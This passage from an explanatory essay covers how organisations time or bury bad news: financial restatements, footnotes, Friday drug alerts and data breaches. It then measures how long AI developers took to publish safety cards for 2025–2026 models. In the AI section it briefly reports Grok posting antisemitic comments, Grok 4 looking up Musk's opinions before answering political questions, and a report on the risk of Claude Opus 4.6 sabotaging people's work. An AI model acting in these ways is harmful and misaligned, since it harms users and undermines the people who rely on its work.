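According to the researchers' report, as quoted by Bansal, when a share price falls after a prominent announcement, it is "easier to link the decline directly to management actions". If the company issues the correction with its quarterly results, its lawyers can blame the decline on the results, much as they can blame it on the economy when economic news comes out the same day.

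The SEC has since limited this choice by requiring companies to file a specific item on an 8-K, numbered 4.02 since 2004, when investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes this requirement as a response to a rise in restatements. But Chung and Cohen (2019), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that companies lack clear guidelines on which errors are serious enough to require the item. A company that judges an error to be minor can still correct it in a less visible document.

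Companies have even more freedom in how they correct an earnings announcement, because no formal guidance covers such errors. Groupon filed an amended 8-K in March 2012, but another company might have put the correct figure in its next periodic report instead.

### What analysts overlook

Eric Hirst and Patrick Hopkins avoided selection bias by running an experiment, published in 1998. They asked 96 professional securities analysts to assess six sets of fictional accounts, according to UT Austin News' *Hirst Wins Research Award for Paper that Informed 2011 Accounting Standards* (2011). The accounts differed in where they showed comprehensive income.

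Comprehensive income can reveal a common way of making profits look better. Suppose a company bought shares for $10 million that are now worth $15 million. Its net income, the profit figure most people look at, excludes the gain until the company sells. Managers can wait for a weak quarter, sell the shares and add $5 million to net income, although the sale makes the company no richer. Comprehensive income includes the gain when the share price rises, so the sale adds nothing to it.

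Some of the fictional accounts showed comprehensive income in a statement of the company's performance, others put it in a less prominent statement, and the rest left it out. Only one of the two fictional companies was using well-timed sales to make its profits look better. Analysts quickly saw where the growth in profits came from when the figure was prominent, but Hirst said they "get fooled" when it was in the less prominent statement.

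The researchers chose where the figure appeared, so the difference can't come from the kind of company that buries bad news. The figure was equally reliable in both places, so analysts had no good reason to give it less weight in one of them. The main limitation is that nobody could trade against the analysts' mistakes, as attentive investors can in a real market.

The accounting rules gave companies a similar choice. From 1998 they had to report comprehensive income but could decide where, and most put it in the statement of changes in equity, according to *Earnings*, a guide for financial analysts (Hirst and Hopkins, 2000). Managers may have wanted to keep an awkward figure away from the profit line. They may also have thought the figure would distract readers, because it is volatile and largely outside managers' control. In 2011 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American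 accounting rules, removed the option of reporting it in the statement of changes in equity, and UT Austin News credits the experiment with helping to bring about the change.

Placement can also make an ordinary year look better than it was. Hirst and Hopkins discuss the 1995 accounts of Harnischfeger Industries, a machinery manufacturer. The income statement listed $17.5 million of merger costs on a separate line, so that readers could see they were unusual. But Harnischfeger included an equally unusual $29 million gain, from selling shares in an affiliated company, in "other income" and mentioned it only in the notes. From the income statement alone, a reader would have put profit before tax and merger costs at $170 million. Without the gain, it was $141 million.

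The next year, Harnischfeger gave the 1995 gain its own line. This made the accounts clearer and lowered the profit that readers would compare with the new results. Hirst and Hopkins cite wider research by Schrand and Walther (2000), which found that managers announcing earnings were more likely to remind investors of a one-off gain in the earlier period than of a one-off loss.

### Missed or rightly discounted?

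Accountants distinguish between recognising an item and disclosing it. A company recognises a cost by entering it in the main tables, where it reduces profit or adds to debt. If the company only discloses the cost, it gives the amount in a note instead.

Hirshleifer and Teoh list several studies in which investors gave recognised items more weight. Aboody (1996) found that the share prices of oil and gas companies reflected a fall in the value of their assets more strongly when the companies recognised it. Amir (1993) found that investors gave too little weight to the cost of retired workers' health care, which companies disclosed only in footnotes, until a debate about a new accounting rule drew attention to it. According to Hirst and Hopkins, the telephone company GTE took a $2.4 billion charge when it adopted the rule in 1992, mostly for benefits that its employees had earned in previous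 years.

Investors may have a good reason to give notes less weight. A company often leaves an item out of the tables because it can't measure it well, and a careful reader should give a rough estimate less weight than a precise figure. As with news released on a quiet date, later price drift can distinguish this explanation from inattention.

Suppose a note discloses a possible loss of $10 a share, and companies end up paying such losses half the time. If investors read the note carefully, they mark the share down by $5. The price then falls another $5 half the time and recovers the $5 otherwise, so there is no predictable drift. If investors miss the note, the price doesn't fall at first, but later falls by $5 on average. Prices did drift this way after the less prominent restatements.

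Researchers disagree about which explanation fits the accounting evidence. Ahmed, Kilic and Lobo (2006) compared derivatives that banks recognised with those they only disclosed, and favoured limited attention or the effort of processing a note as the explanation. In *Evidence that Market Participants Assess Recognized and Disclosed Items Similarly*, Bratten, Choudhary and Schipper (2013) used leases to test the role of reliability.

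At the time, companies recognised some leases as debt and only disclosed others, known as operating leases. The notes listed future payments on operating leases, so readers could estimate the missing debt. For example, payments of $10 million a year for five years are equivalent to a debt of about $42 million at 6% interest. Bratten and colleagues estimated the missing debt in this way for companies with both types of lease, then compared each kind of debt with measures of how much lenders and shareholders charged the companies for capital.

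Both kinds of lease were related to the cost of capital to a similar extent. They differed only when the lease disclosures were less reliable, as one would expect if investors read the notes and judged them sensibly. Bratten and colleagues limit their conclusion to disclosures that are easy to notice, simple to convert into balance-sheet amounts and not based on managers' estimates. Lease payments meet all three conditions, but the likely cost of a lawsuit meets few. Professional lenders also routinely look for leases, because every retailer and airline has them.

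Events around the end of a financial year allow a better comparison, since managers don't choose how to report them. If a fire destroys a factory on 30 December, the company deducts the loss from that year's profit. If the fire happens on 2 January, before the accounts are published, the company only describes it in a note. Researchers who compared such events found that investors initially reacted more strongly when companies had to deduct the loss. They found some evidence that investors underreacted to the notes, and none that differences in reliability explained the gap. But the gap was so large that it may not have come from the accounting treatment alone.

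Other research on these events found that the response to a disclosed loss came late, when the company included the loss in the next quarter's earnings. There was less delay for companies followed by more analysts, which fits better with analysts helping others understand the note than with everyone deliberately discounting it.

### New wording in an old document

In a long filing, bad news may appear outside the footnotes, as a few new sentences in a section that the company has copied from last year's report. To notice them, a reader has to compare two almost identical documents.

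*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) studied these changes using the complete history of US companies' annual and quarterly filings. One simple way to measure them is to divide the number of distinct words that appear in both years' reports by the number that appear in either. If the two reports use 2,000 distinct words in total and share 1,800 of them, the similarity is 90%.

A strategy of buying shares in companies that had changed their reports least, and selling short those that had changed them most, earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk, or more than 22% a year. This was the best result from several versions of the strategy. Changes to the annual report also predicted lower profits, later news and bankruptcies, which suggests that the changed text contained real information, most of it bad.

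Share prices did not move when companies filed the reports. In the restatement study, by contrast, they fell 1.5% within three days even when the news was in a footnote. If investors had read the new wording and sensibly given it little weight, the shares would not have gone on to do so badly. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors overlooked the changes.

Their evidence does little to show whether companies wanted this. A company facing a new lawsuit or a weaker market has to update its risk factors, which is hard to do without changing the wording. Its managers may even have expected the new sentences to attract attention. The same comparison would work on any document that an organisation publishes repeatedly in a similar form, including AI developers' system cards.

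### A rule about prominence

Companies often publish their own profit figure alongside the one that accounting rules require. They call it adjusted, pro forma or non-GAAP profit (GAAP is generally accepted accounting principles, the American rules), and it usually leaves out costs that managers consider unusual.

The two figures can be far apart. Hirshleifer and Teoh cite a press report on the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies. In the first three quarters of 2001, these companies announced pro forma profits of $19.1 billion and reported losses of $82.3 billion to the SEC. One of them, the fibre-optics company JDS Uniphase, opened a press release with a pro forma profit of $160 million. Its GAAP loss of $1.3 billion came about 1,000 words later.

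Since 2003, Item 10(e) of the SEC's Regulation S-K has required a company that includes its own financial measure in a filing to give the closest GAAP figure "equal or greater prominence" and to show how to get from one figure to the other. The rule also covers the earnings releases that companies attach to an 8-K.

SEC staff say a company breaks the rule if, for example, it puts only the adjusted figure in a headline, places it before the GAAP figure or prints it in larger type. JDS Uniphase would now have to mention the loss first. A company also may not call its adjusted profit "exceptional" without describing the GAAP result just as prominently.

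Investors would have lost useful information if the SEC had banned adjusted figures from filings. If a company sells its headquarters once in 50 years, its profit without the sale is a better guide to next year. In Hirshleifer and Teoh's model, adjusted figures make investors too optimistic, yet they can still bring share prices closer to what companies are worth. Requiring equal prominence keeps the information and makes the optimism harder to exploit.

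The rule applies only to financial measures that have a GAAP equivalent. It does not govern where a company mentions a lawsuit, a failed product or a weakness in its controls, so Groupon could wait until the sixth paragraph to mention its material weakness.

### Machines that read everything

Language models can read a whole filing in seconds, so they could make it harder to hide bad news in one. In Hirshleifer and Teoh's model, κ would fall as more investors used language models, and prices would respond to notes and new wording the same day a company filed them.

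However, investors could compare filings with little effort long before language models. EDGAR was already free during much of the period that Cohen and colleagues studied, and a simple program can count changed words, yet the strategy remained profitable. Language models can also help judge what a change means, such as whether a new sentence describes a lawsuit or just fixes the grammar. That may persuade more investors to compare filings.

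A little recent evidence suggests that the opportunity has not disappeared. Sun, from a student trading group at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the Lazy Prices strategy on data from January 2020 to June 2026. The strategy earned more relative to its risk than a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. If investors had begun to notice every change in wording, it should have stopped working.

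This is weak evidence, because a strategy can beat an index for reasons unrelated to the wording of annual reports. The period also begins almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so strong early returns could hide a later decline. A better test would compare returns before and after language models became widely available, and check whether share prices now move when companies file.

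Even then, many people would read a model's summary instead of the filing. If the model leaves out a footnote because it seems minor, those readers will miss it as they would have before, and investors who rely on the same model may all miss it.

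## Is safety news also released when few people are watching?

An investor who misses a footnote may pay too much for a share, though the price adjusts once others have read it. But later publicity can't undo an injury to a patient who kept taking a drug after missing a warning about it.

Safety news also has to reach more people than financial news to be effective. A few attentive traders can move a share price for everyone, but a doctor who reads a drug warning mostly protects her own patients.

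### Drug warnings on Fridays

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues safety alerts about newly discovered dangers of drugs already on sale. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2020) found that Friday was the most common day for these alerts between 1999 and 2016. Friday alerts also reached fewer people. Users shared them 34% less on social media, 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them, and they were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage.

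deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss of coverage when companies announced earnings on a Friday. One possible reason is that financial journalists know when earnings are coming, whereas drug alerts usually arrive without notice.

*Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), an article from the medical news site Medscape, describes how the researchers looked for harm to patients. For each of 441 alerts, they counted the reports in the FDA's side-effect database that named the drug as the main suspected cause, and checked how far the number had fallen after one, three and six months. If an alert works, doctors prescribe the drug less often and fewer reports arrive.

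Reports of side effects fell less after Friday alerts than after alerts on other weekdays. Diestre and colleagues estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce reports of all side effects by 9% to 12%, of serious complications by 6% to 15% and of deaths by 22% to 36%. The difference shrank over the longer periods, which suggests that the news eventually reached doctors.

Anyone can send a report to the database, and the FDA does not verify them all. Publicity might also prompt doctors to report side effects they would otherwise have ignored. The best-publicised alerts would then attract the most extra reports, making the harm from Friday alerts look smaller than it is. This problem may be minor. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, found a short-term increase in reports for 21 drugs after real alerts, but a similar increase for 25 drugs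 after randomly chosen dates.

The estimate for deaths needs the most caution. If better publicity only reduces the number of people taking a drug, deaths and other side effects should fall by similar proportions, but the estimated fall in deaths is more than twice as large. The patients in most danger may have stopped taking the drug first, or deaths may have been rare enough for chance to distort the figure. The count also leaves out any harm to patients who gave up a useful drug or switched to another with its own side effects.

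### Who chose the Friday?

In the study, alerts about drugs from companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to come out on a Friday. About a third of them did, compared with the 20% expected if the agency spread alerts evenly over the working week. Alerts about other companies' drugs were spread more evenly, with Thursday as common as Friday. The FDA sets the date of an alert, so the results don't show that drug companies choose Fridays.

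A company with good contacts at the agency might have asked for a Friday. But companies that lobby may also argue longer about the wording of an alert, and officials who want to finish before the weekend would publish it on a Friday. The researchers wrote that they "do not and cannot answer" in their study why this behaviour occurs. Letters and meeting notes from the weeks before an alert would be better evidence of a request. It would also help to know whether a company's share of Friday alerts rose after it began to lobby.

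In *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?*, an FDA press officer said that the agency publishes alerts as soon as it has all the information and can't hold them back. Diestre thinks the agency should delay a Friday alert until the following week, because the extra attention would more than make up for the delay.

For example, suppose a drug causes 100 side effects a month, and an alert would reduce this to 90 if sent on Friday or 81 if sent on Monday. Waiting until Monday means three more days at the old rate, or about 10 side effects. The other 27 days add about 73, for a total of 83 instead of 90. Waiting would be worse for a contaminated batch that could kill people over the weekend. The agency could also publish on Friday and resend the alert on Monday, which would take little extra work.

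Joseph Ross, a medical researcher at Yale, accepts that the Friday effect is real but thinks the day matters much less than whether the FDA issues an alert at all. Pharmacists, prescribing software and professional guidelines pass the warning on over time, and the guidelines, which are the slowest, will not depend on the weekday. Friday alerts may also have become less common. Diestre took a quick, informal look at alerts from the two or three years before the article and saw few issued on Fridays.

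### Data breaches on busy days

Companies have more control over when they announce a data breach, which is the theft or accidental release of information such as passwords or medical records. Delay can hurt customers, who would otherwise know to change their passwords or watch their bank accounts.

Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied announcements by US listed companies from 2008 to 2018. Their universities have published different counts of the breaches they examined, with more than 8,000 in Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022) and more than 2,700 in FIU Business Now (2023), a magazine from Florida International University.

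The researchers measured news pressure, or how much other news competes for attention on a given day. They counted the items in a front-page column of business news in the Wall Street Journal, leaving out any about data breaches. They then used the days when many companies report quarterly results to isolate the part of news pressure that companies could have predicted.

When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation above average, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. That is about 104 announcements instead of an expected 100, so most companies evidently didn't wait for a busy news day. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches, those with causes inside the company, and those that exposed health data or login details. These include the breaches most harmful to customers and most embarrassing to companies.

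Disclosing a breach on a crowded earnings day is an imperfect sign of intent. A company may disclose a breach in its quarterly report simply because the report was due, which would put more disclosures on busy days even if no one was trying to hide them. This does not readily explain why breaches caused by a company's own mistakes followed the pattern more closely.

The effect on share prices looks much larger. The median company lost an estimated $347 million of market value when news pressure was average and $85 million when it was one standard deviation higher. INFORMS's *Firms Time Announcements of Data Breaches to Bury the Bad News* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, attributes this difference to strategic timing and says that companies time the announcements "intentionally". The paper's abstract says only that strategic timing "might explain" why earlier studies disagreed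 about how markets respond to breaches.

The caution is justified, because the price comparison is between busy days and average ones, regardless of why a company chose the date. It also uses actual news pressure, which includes news nobody could have predicted. Companies may also have postponed part of the loss rather than avoided it. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that on crowded earnings days, the first response was weaker and the later response was stronger.

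Deadlines affect how freely a company can choose when to report a breach. American states allowed between 30 and 90 days, according to the Munich university, while the European Union allows 72 hours. A company can nearly always wait for the next earnings season if it has 90 days, but usually not if it has 72 hours. Foerderer and Schuetz recommend keeping this leeway as small as possible.

They also plan to repeat the study under a 2022 US law that sets a 72-hour limit for reporting certain cyber incidents. If the pattern disappears when companies can no longer wait, that would be good evidence that they had been choosing when to report. However, a report to the government need not be public, so companies might still be able to choose when their customers find out.

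### Why predictable news helps to show intent

Officials can plan to take an unpopular decision just before a World Cup final, but not just before an earthquake, which they can't predict. If they tend to take such decisions before both kinds of event, the cause is probably something other than planning. If they do so only before scheduled events, they probably planned the timing.

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, used this reasoning to study whether Israeli forces timed attacks on Palestinians for when American television was busy with other news. They measured news pressure by how much time the evening news on three networks gave to its top three stories, excluding any about Israel or Palestine. Between September 2000 and November 2011, deadly Israeli attacks were more likely when news pressure was high the next day.

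That alone could mislead, because an event like the war in Iraq might affect both the news and Israeli strategy. The researchers therefore listed events with dates fixed in advance, such as American elections, presidential inaugurations and the World Cup. They left out the State of the Union address and the party conventions, where politicians often talk about the Middle East.

Israeli forces carried out deadly attacks on 53.2% of days with these events and 38.7% of other days. The difference was about 11 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for the weekday, month, year and recent Palestinian attacks.

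They then repeated the analysis with 106 deadly disasters in the United States, which also filled the news but could not have been foreseen. They found no clear connection with the attacks. They also found none for targeted killings of individual militants, which the military considered too urgent to postpone, or for attacks with light weapons, which were less likely to kill civilians and bring bad publicity.

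Chance is unlikely to explain all these results, but they don't show that the press was the only concern, since an American election also distracts American officials who might otherwise object. There is direct evidence, though, that commanders thought about coverage. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become the Israeli military's chief of staff, said that officers could take the effect of a photograph on CNN into account when deciding whether to send in a tank.

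In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (2019), Djourelova and Durante applied a similar test to 1,647 executive orders from 1979 to 2016. US presidents can use these orders to direct the government without a vote in Congress. Executive orders are closer to safety notices because each is a dated document and the president decides when to sign it.

Presidents were more likely to sign an order the day before a busy news day, but only when the opposing party controlled Congress and was likely to criticise them. Five more minutes of top stories on the next day's news raised the chance of a signing by 2.3 percentage points, from about 10%. Routine orders did not follow the pattern. The timing was related to predictable news, but not to mass shootings, earthquakes or terrorist attacks.

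Someone with an announcement ready can still take advantage of a surprise event. Djourelova and Durante quote a memo that Jo Moore, a British government adviser, sent on 11 September 2001, calling it "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". So an announcement made a few hours after a disaster may be deliberately timed. For this test, researchers should compare announcements around scheduled events only with those made before a surprise, when nobody could have known it was coming.

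### Testing other safety notices

Researchers could use the calendar test in any industry that publishes dated notices, such as car recalls or warnings about faulty medical equipment. They need the dates of the notices and a list of events scheduled in advance. They should choose the events before looking at the notices, because almost any date is close to something newsworthy. For listed companies, elections and sports tournaments would be better than earnings season.

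Researchers also need to know who set each date, because a cluster of notices on busy days is not evidence of the company's choice if a regulator set the dates. When the company chose, they can compare the timing of its damaging notices with that of its routine ones, or of notices it had to publish at once with those it could postpone. A company trying to avoid attention would mainly move the damaging notices that could wait.

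The design that Diestre and colleagues used needs more information, because researchers must measure what people did after the warning. For a car recall, this could be the share of owners who had the fault repaired within three months. But the design would let researchers find out whether a quiet date leaves people in danger without first proving that anyone chose the date because it was quiet.

All these tests are unreliable with small numbers of notices. Suppose a company publishes 20 notices and six fall on the busiest fifth of days, instead of the expected four. Chance alone would produce six or more about 20% of the time. With 100 notices, chance would put 30 or more on those days only about 1% of the time. An effect as small as the one Foerderer and Schuetz found would take thousands of notices to detect, far more than AI developers have published about their own incidents.

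## Do AI developers publish safety reports after the model is already in use?

AI developers sometimes publish safety reports after a model is already in use. Outsiders used three of the eight flagship models from 2025 and 2026 in the table below, two from Google and one from xAI, for one to six weeks before they could read a system card. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published cards for the other five within a day of release. The exact delay depends on which day counts as the launch, and some cards are missing only if two versions of a model count as separate models.

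### Which dates count

The documentation lag is easier to measure than a company's timing of bad news, because it needs only two dates:

lag = date of the first system card − date of first outside access

First outside access means the first day customers or partners could use the model for their own work, even if the developer limited their number or called the release a preview. It excludes outside testers whom developers invite to look for dangers beforehand. If testers counted, any card that reported their findings would be late, because they have to use the model first.

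The date of the first card can be hard to establish because developers revise their cards. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is 27 June 2025, although Google had published a card by 17 April. Anyone who relied on the list would calculate a lag of about three months instead of three weeks.

Journalists write about missing cards more often than about cards published on time, so a table built from news reports would make late cards look more common than they are. The first table therefore covers flagships, meaning models that the developer presented as its most capable general model at the time, whether or not anyone complained about the card.

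Flagship models without exact dates are left out because their lag can't be calculated in days. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection of 28 cards from nine developers, gives only a month for GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The collection also can't be used to find models that lack cards, because its makers built it from existing cards.

| Flagship | First outside access | First card | Lag in days | Developer's explanation |
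|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 (research preview) | Same day | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 (preview) | By 17 April 2025 | About 21 | Fuller report due after general release |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0–1 | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 17 July to 20 August 2025 | 8–42 | No reply to journalists |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | By 6 February 2026 | 0–1 | |
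| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | Same day | 0 | |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Same day | 0 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (selected partners) | 13 October 2026 | 13 | Phased release while it refined safeguards |

The median lag between a model's release and its safety report is a day or less. The average could be as high as ten days, but Grok 4 would account for more than half of the total lag.

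The table probably makes Google look worse than it was. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and last updated the model's card on 18 November, so the lag was at most 17 days and may have been zero. The table omits Meta for lack of exact dates. However, Meta had published a report on Llama 4 by 9 April 2025, and Free Systems lists cards for two versions of Meta's newer Muse Spark model.

The second table includes releases because they drew criticism, so combining it with the first table would give a misleading rate of late cards.

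| Release | First outside access | First card | Lag in days | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 (most expensive plan) | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Testing came before launch |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | | "Not a frontier model" |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | | Same model as Thinking, on one reading |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | | Same model as Thinking, on one reading |

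### When does a launch begin?

For deep research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, the lag depends on which subscribers' access counts as the release. OpenAI opened the tool to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan on 2 February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). It published the tool's system card on 25 February, the same day it began giving access to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan, as the programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog. The lag is 23 days for a Pro subscriber and zero for a Plus subscriber.

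OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company ran its safety tests before giving Pro users access. If so, the results existed by 2 February and only the publication was late. The results were not alarming by OpenAI's own standard, which allowed it to release anything rated medium risk or lower. The company rated the tool medium risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion.

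Five days after the launch, and 18 days before the card came out, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on voluntary safety commitments in an update for a summit in Paris. The update listed "transparent reporting" among the ways OpenAI was advancing its safety work.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the delay depends even more on which release date is used. Google released the model as a preview in late March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later. It still called the model a preview on 9 May, in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), so the six-page card came out more than 22 days before general release.

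| | Lag from first outside access | Lag from wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 23 days | 0 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 21 days | Below −22 days |

Many people may be able to use a model even when it is labeled a "preview." Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google was offering the Gemini preview through two of its products and making it widely available to American college students. A developer can also publish a card on time for a preview. OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025 and dated its card the same day.

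General release is a reasonable point from which to measure the lag in safety reporting for a business that won't build on a model until it is finished. First outside access is a better starting point for someone worried about misuse by strangers, because that is when strangers could begin misusing the model. It is also harder for a developer to postpone by changing what it calls the release.

### What Google and its critics said

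Fortune began asking about the Gemini model card within days of the release. A Google spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google had still not published the card a week later.

When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". It lacked details of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for biological weapons. He suggested this meant that Google had released the model before finishing its tests, or that it now held back its results until a model was available to everyone.

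Google's stated policy partly supports the second suggestion. The company said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, and it later did so for the 2.5 family. This explains why the long report came later, but not why the short card took three weeks, since Google published the card while the model was still a preview.

Bankston first reacted like the suspicious buyer in Milgrom's theory. A late card can therefore attract attention that a punctual one would not. The company didn't escape notice by waiting, but readers of the articles could learn only that the card was missing, not what was in it.

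### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 at an event on Wednesday 9 July 2025. The day before, an earlier version had posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Nobody mentioned this during the hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), though Musk had addressed it separately earlier that day.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not published a model card for Grok 4 as of 17 July and did not answer questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

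xAI published a model card for Grok 4 after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which is 42 days after the launch. An earlier version may have existed, so the lag was between eight and 42 days.

In the meantime, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the model's instructions. Even if xAI had published a card at release, it might not have mentioned this behaviour, because the company said it spotted the problem afterwards.

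xAI has since become more punctual, at least in one case. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), and xAI's *Model Card* (2026) has the same date. It also published cards for two models in between, Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026.

### A prompt card may not be a finished one

xAI published the Grok 4.6 card on launch day. Five days later, it issued a revision that corrected the results of four tests, including one on self-harm, so the correct figures for those tests came out after the model was already in use.

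Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work on 10 February 2026, five days after it released the model, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). The main card must have come out within a day of the release, since Anthropic first revised it on 6 February. The company revised the card three times that month, mostly to make small corrections. A researcher who looked only at the main card would record a lag of no more than a day and miss the later report.

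OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and updated it the next day. The update added information about safeguards for customers who build the model into their own software, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company documents.

A developer that publishes its safety report a few days after launch may be waiting until its figures are right, while another may publish a rough report at launch and correct it later. The rough report is better for readers who must decide immediately whether to use a model, provided the developer lists its corrections, as Anthropic and xAI did.

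### Models covered by another model's card

OpenAI did not plan to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many standard tests, and OpenAI published a safety report for those two the week it released GPT-4.1.

A plausible argument behind this is that if a stronger model is safe enough to release, a weaker one should be too. But that holds only if GPT-4.1 was weaker in every dangerous respect and had equally good safeguards, which people outside the company could not check. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model with published safety tests. Those tests had found certain risks below the level at which OpenAI would refuse to release a model. As Kahn and Nolan point out, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that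 level.

The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro is about what a model is. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a card for Thinking only. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objected that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risks, such as biological research and cyberattacks. (SOTA stands for "state of the art", and evals are tests.)

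They corrected themselves after a reader explained that Pro probably wasn't a separate model. It appears to be the Thinking model with extra software that makes several attempts at a question and selects the best answer. As the reader understood it, OpenAI's view is that if the model is safe even when someone builds malicious software around it, OpenAI's own software can't make it unsafe. On that view, the Thinking card also covers Pro, so there was no lag.

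The critics replied that the whole system's capabilities are what matter. OpenAI charges much more for Pro and lists it separately for software developers. The company had also tested a Pro version before. In the GPT-5 card, it explained that multiple attempts can improve performance, and that it had measured the Pro version's biological abilities because the ordinary version was close to its "High" risk threshold.

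That precedent suggests that developers should test the stronger configuration whenever the ordinary one is near a threshold. Whether OpenAI should have done so for GPT-5.4 depends on how near that model was to a threshold, and the company may have run such tests without publishing them. Even the critics thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI blocks dangerous requests.

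xAI's Grok 4 Heavy raises similar questions. It launched on the same day as Grok 4 and also follows several lines of reasoning at once, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*.

Outsiders took a long time to notice the gap. Mahajan and the co-author found it only after accidentally spending $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The score was surprisingly high, and when they looked for OpenAI's figures to compare it with, they found no card for the Pro version. They later learned that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that a few people had already pointed it out. The missing disclosure was easy to overlook, as in Hirshleifer and colleagues' model, and the card for a closely related AI model made it even easier to overlook.

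### Did Gemini 3.5 have a safety report?

Google published a safety card for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and last updated it on 19 May. Some critics said that Google had released Gemini 3.5 without one, which was either wrong at the time or soon became wrong. The newsletter handyai, for example, wrote in *Model Drop* that the company had published no safety card for Flash and had not promised one by any date.

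The complaint is fairer if it refers to a full report. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had published a separate document on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covered weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It was still the only such report on a version of Google DeepMind's safety page from after mid-April 2026.

Google relied mainly on tests of an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assess the dangers of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) says that 3.1 Pro was the company's most capable model overall and had not reached any of its danger thresholds, so 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach them either. Google also ran extra cybersecurity tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had come close enough to the cybersecurity threshold to trigger an alert.

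Google's results show why the exception was needed. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower than 3.1 Pro on abstract puzzles (72.1% compared with 77.1%) but higher on a test of coding tasks in a computer terminal (76.2% compared with 70.3%). A model can be weaker overall and still be stronger at something dangerous. This also weakens OpenAI's reason for not writing a card for GPT-4.1. Google at least explained its reasoning in a card, where readers could judge it.

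Google never published a model card for Gemini 3.5 Pro because it didn't release the model. It appears to have concentrated on Gemini 4 instead, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*.

### The autumn of 2026

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's new flagship on 30 September as "rolling out soon". The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reported that a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists was already getting access that day through the Fairwind programme. Google's list dates the model card to 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's account of its safety work, was published the same day, so the card probably first appeared then.

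The card therefore came out 13 days after the first outside access. Google had set no date for general release when it announced the model, so the card may not have been late for most customers.

During those two weeks, fewer people had access to Argon, and a small group of vetted partners is much less likely to misuse a model than the public. But these partners and Google's own teams were to receive Argon without its cyber guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

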